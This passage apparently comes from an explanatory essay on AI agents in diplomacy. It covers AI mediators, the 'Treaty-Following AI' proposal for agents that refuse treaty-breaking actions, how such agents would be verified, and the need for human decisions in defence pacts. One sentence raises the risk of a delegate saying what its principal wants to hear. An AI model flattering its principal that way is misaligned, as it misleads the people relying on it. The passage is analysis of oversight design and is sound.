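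This would remove some of the ignorance that leads to conflict while still requiring a signature. But a country can sometimes gain by lying to the mediator, and no system yet offers the security that high-stakes talks would need. Developers also don't know how to ensure that a delegate serves its principal's real interests instead of saying what the principal wants to hear. The same tools could help companies fix prices or a small group plan a coup. Trials on minor matters, such as the temperature of an office, would reveal some of these faults while little is at stake.

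*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes a way for governments to bind the agents themselves. A state's agent would loyally follow the state's instructions but refuse any action that broke a designated treaty. The two river countries could sign a treaty that forbids agents to lock in a demand without a minister's approval. If every agent on both sides obeyed it, neither country could gain by dropping the approval requirement, and neither would have to settle for 40 because it had kept it.

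Monitoring such a treaty could also be less intrusive, since each state would check how the other's agents are built instead of tracking everything they do. The check would still be demanding, because a government would have to show that the agent its rival inspected is the one it uses, and that no other agent is doing the forbidden work. The agents would also have to interpret treaty language, which diplomats often leave vague on purpose. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that technical, legal and political obstacles remain, including the question of when a state is responsible for what its agent does.

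A treaty's content matters as much as whether AI agents follow it. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that these agents could strengthen compliance with agreements such as mutual defence pacts. An ally that is certain to respond may deter an attack. But if the agents had to act as soon as they detected an attack, a false alarm could bring several countries into a war within minutes, much as in Critch's story. A defence treaty for AI agents would therefore need to state that a human decides whether an attack has taken place.
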